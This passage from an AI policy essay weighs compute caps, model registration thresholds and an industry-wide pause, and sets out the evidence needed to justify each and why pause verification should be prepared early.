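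Limits on computing power appeal to people who distrust such tests, because computation is easier to measure than danger. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and sometimes steal from them. Casper and colleagues point out that if developers had to register any model above a certain size, a badly placed threshold would mean only some unnecessary paperwork. But a cap that stops research would needlessly delay medical and scientific benefits if AI is not close to being dangerous, so its supporters need evidence that the danger is close.

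A long, industry-wide pause needs the strongest evidence. Its supporters have to show that the danger is grave, that tests will not reveal it in time, and that researchers could use the pause to reduce it. An AI winning a mathematics medal earlier than expected shows none of this. Preparing for a pause is much easier to justify. Governments would need ways to verify that other countries had stopped, and if they began developing these only after deciding to pause, the pause would start years late.
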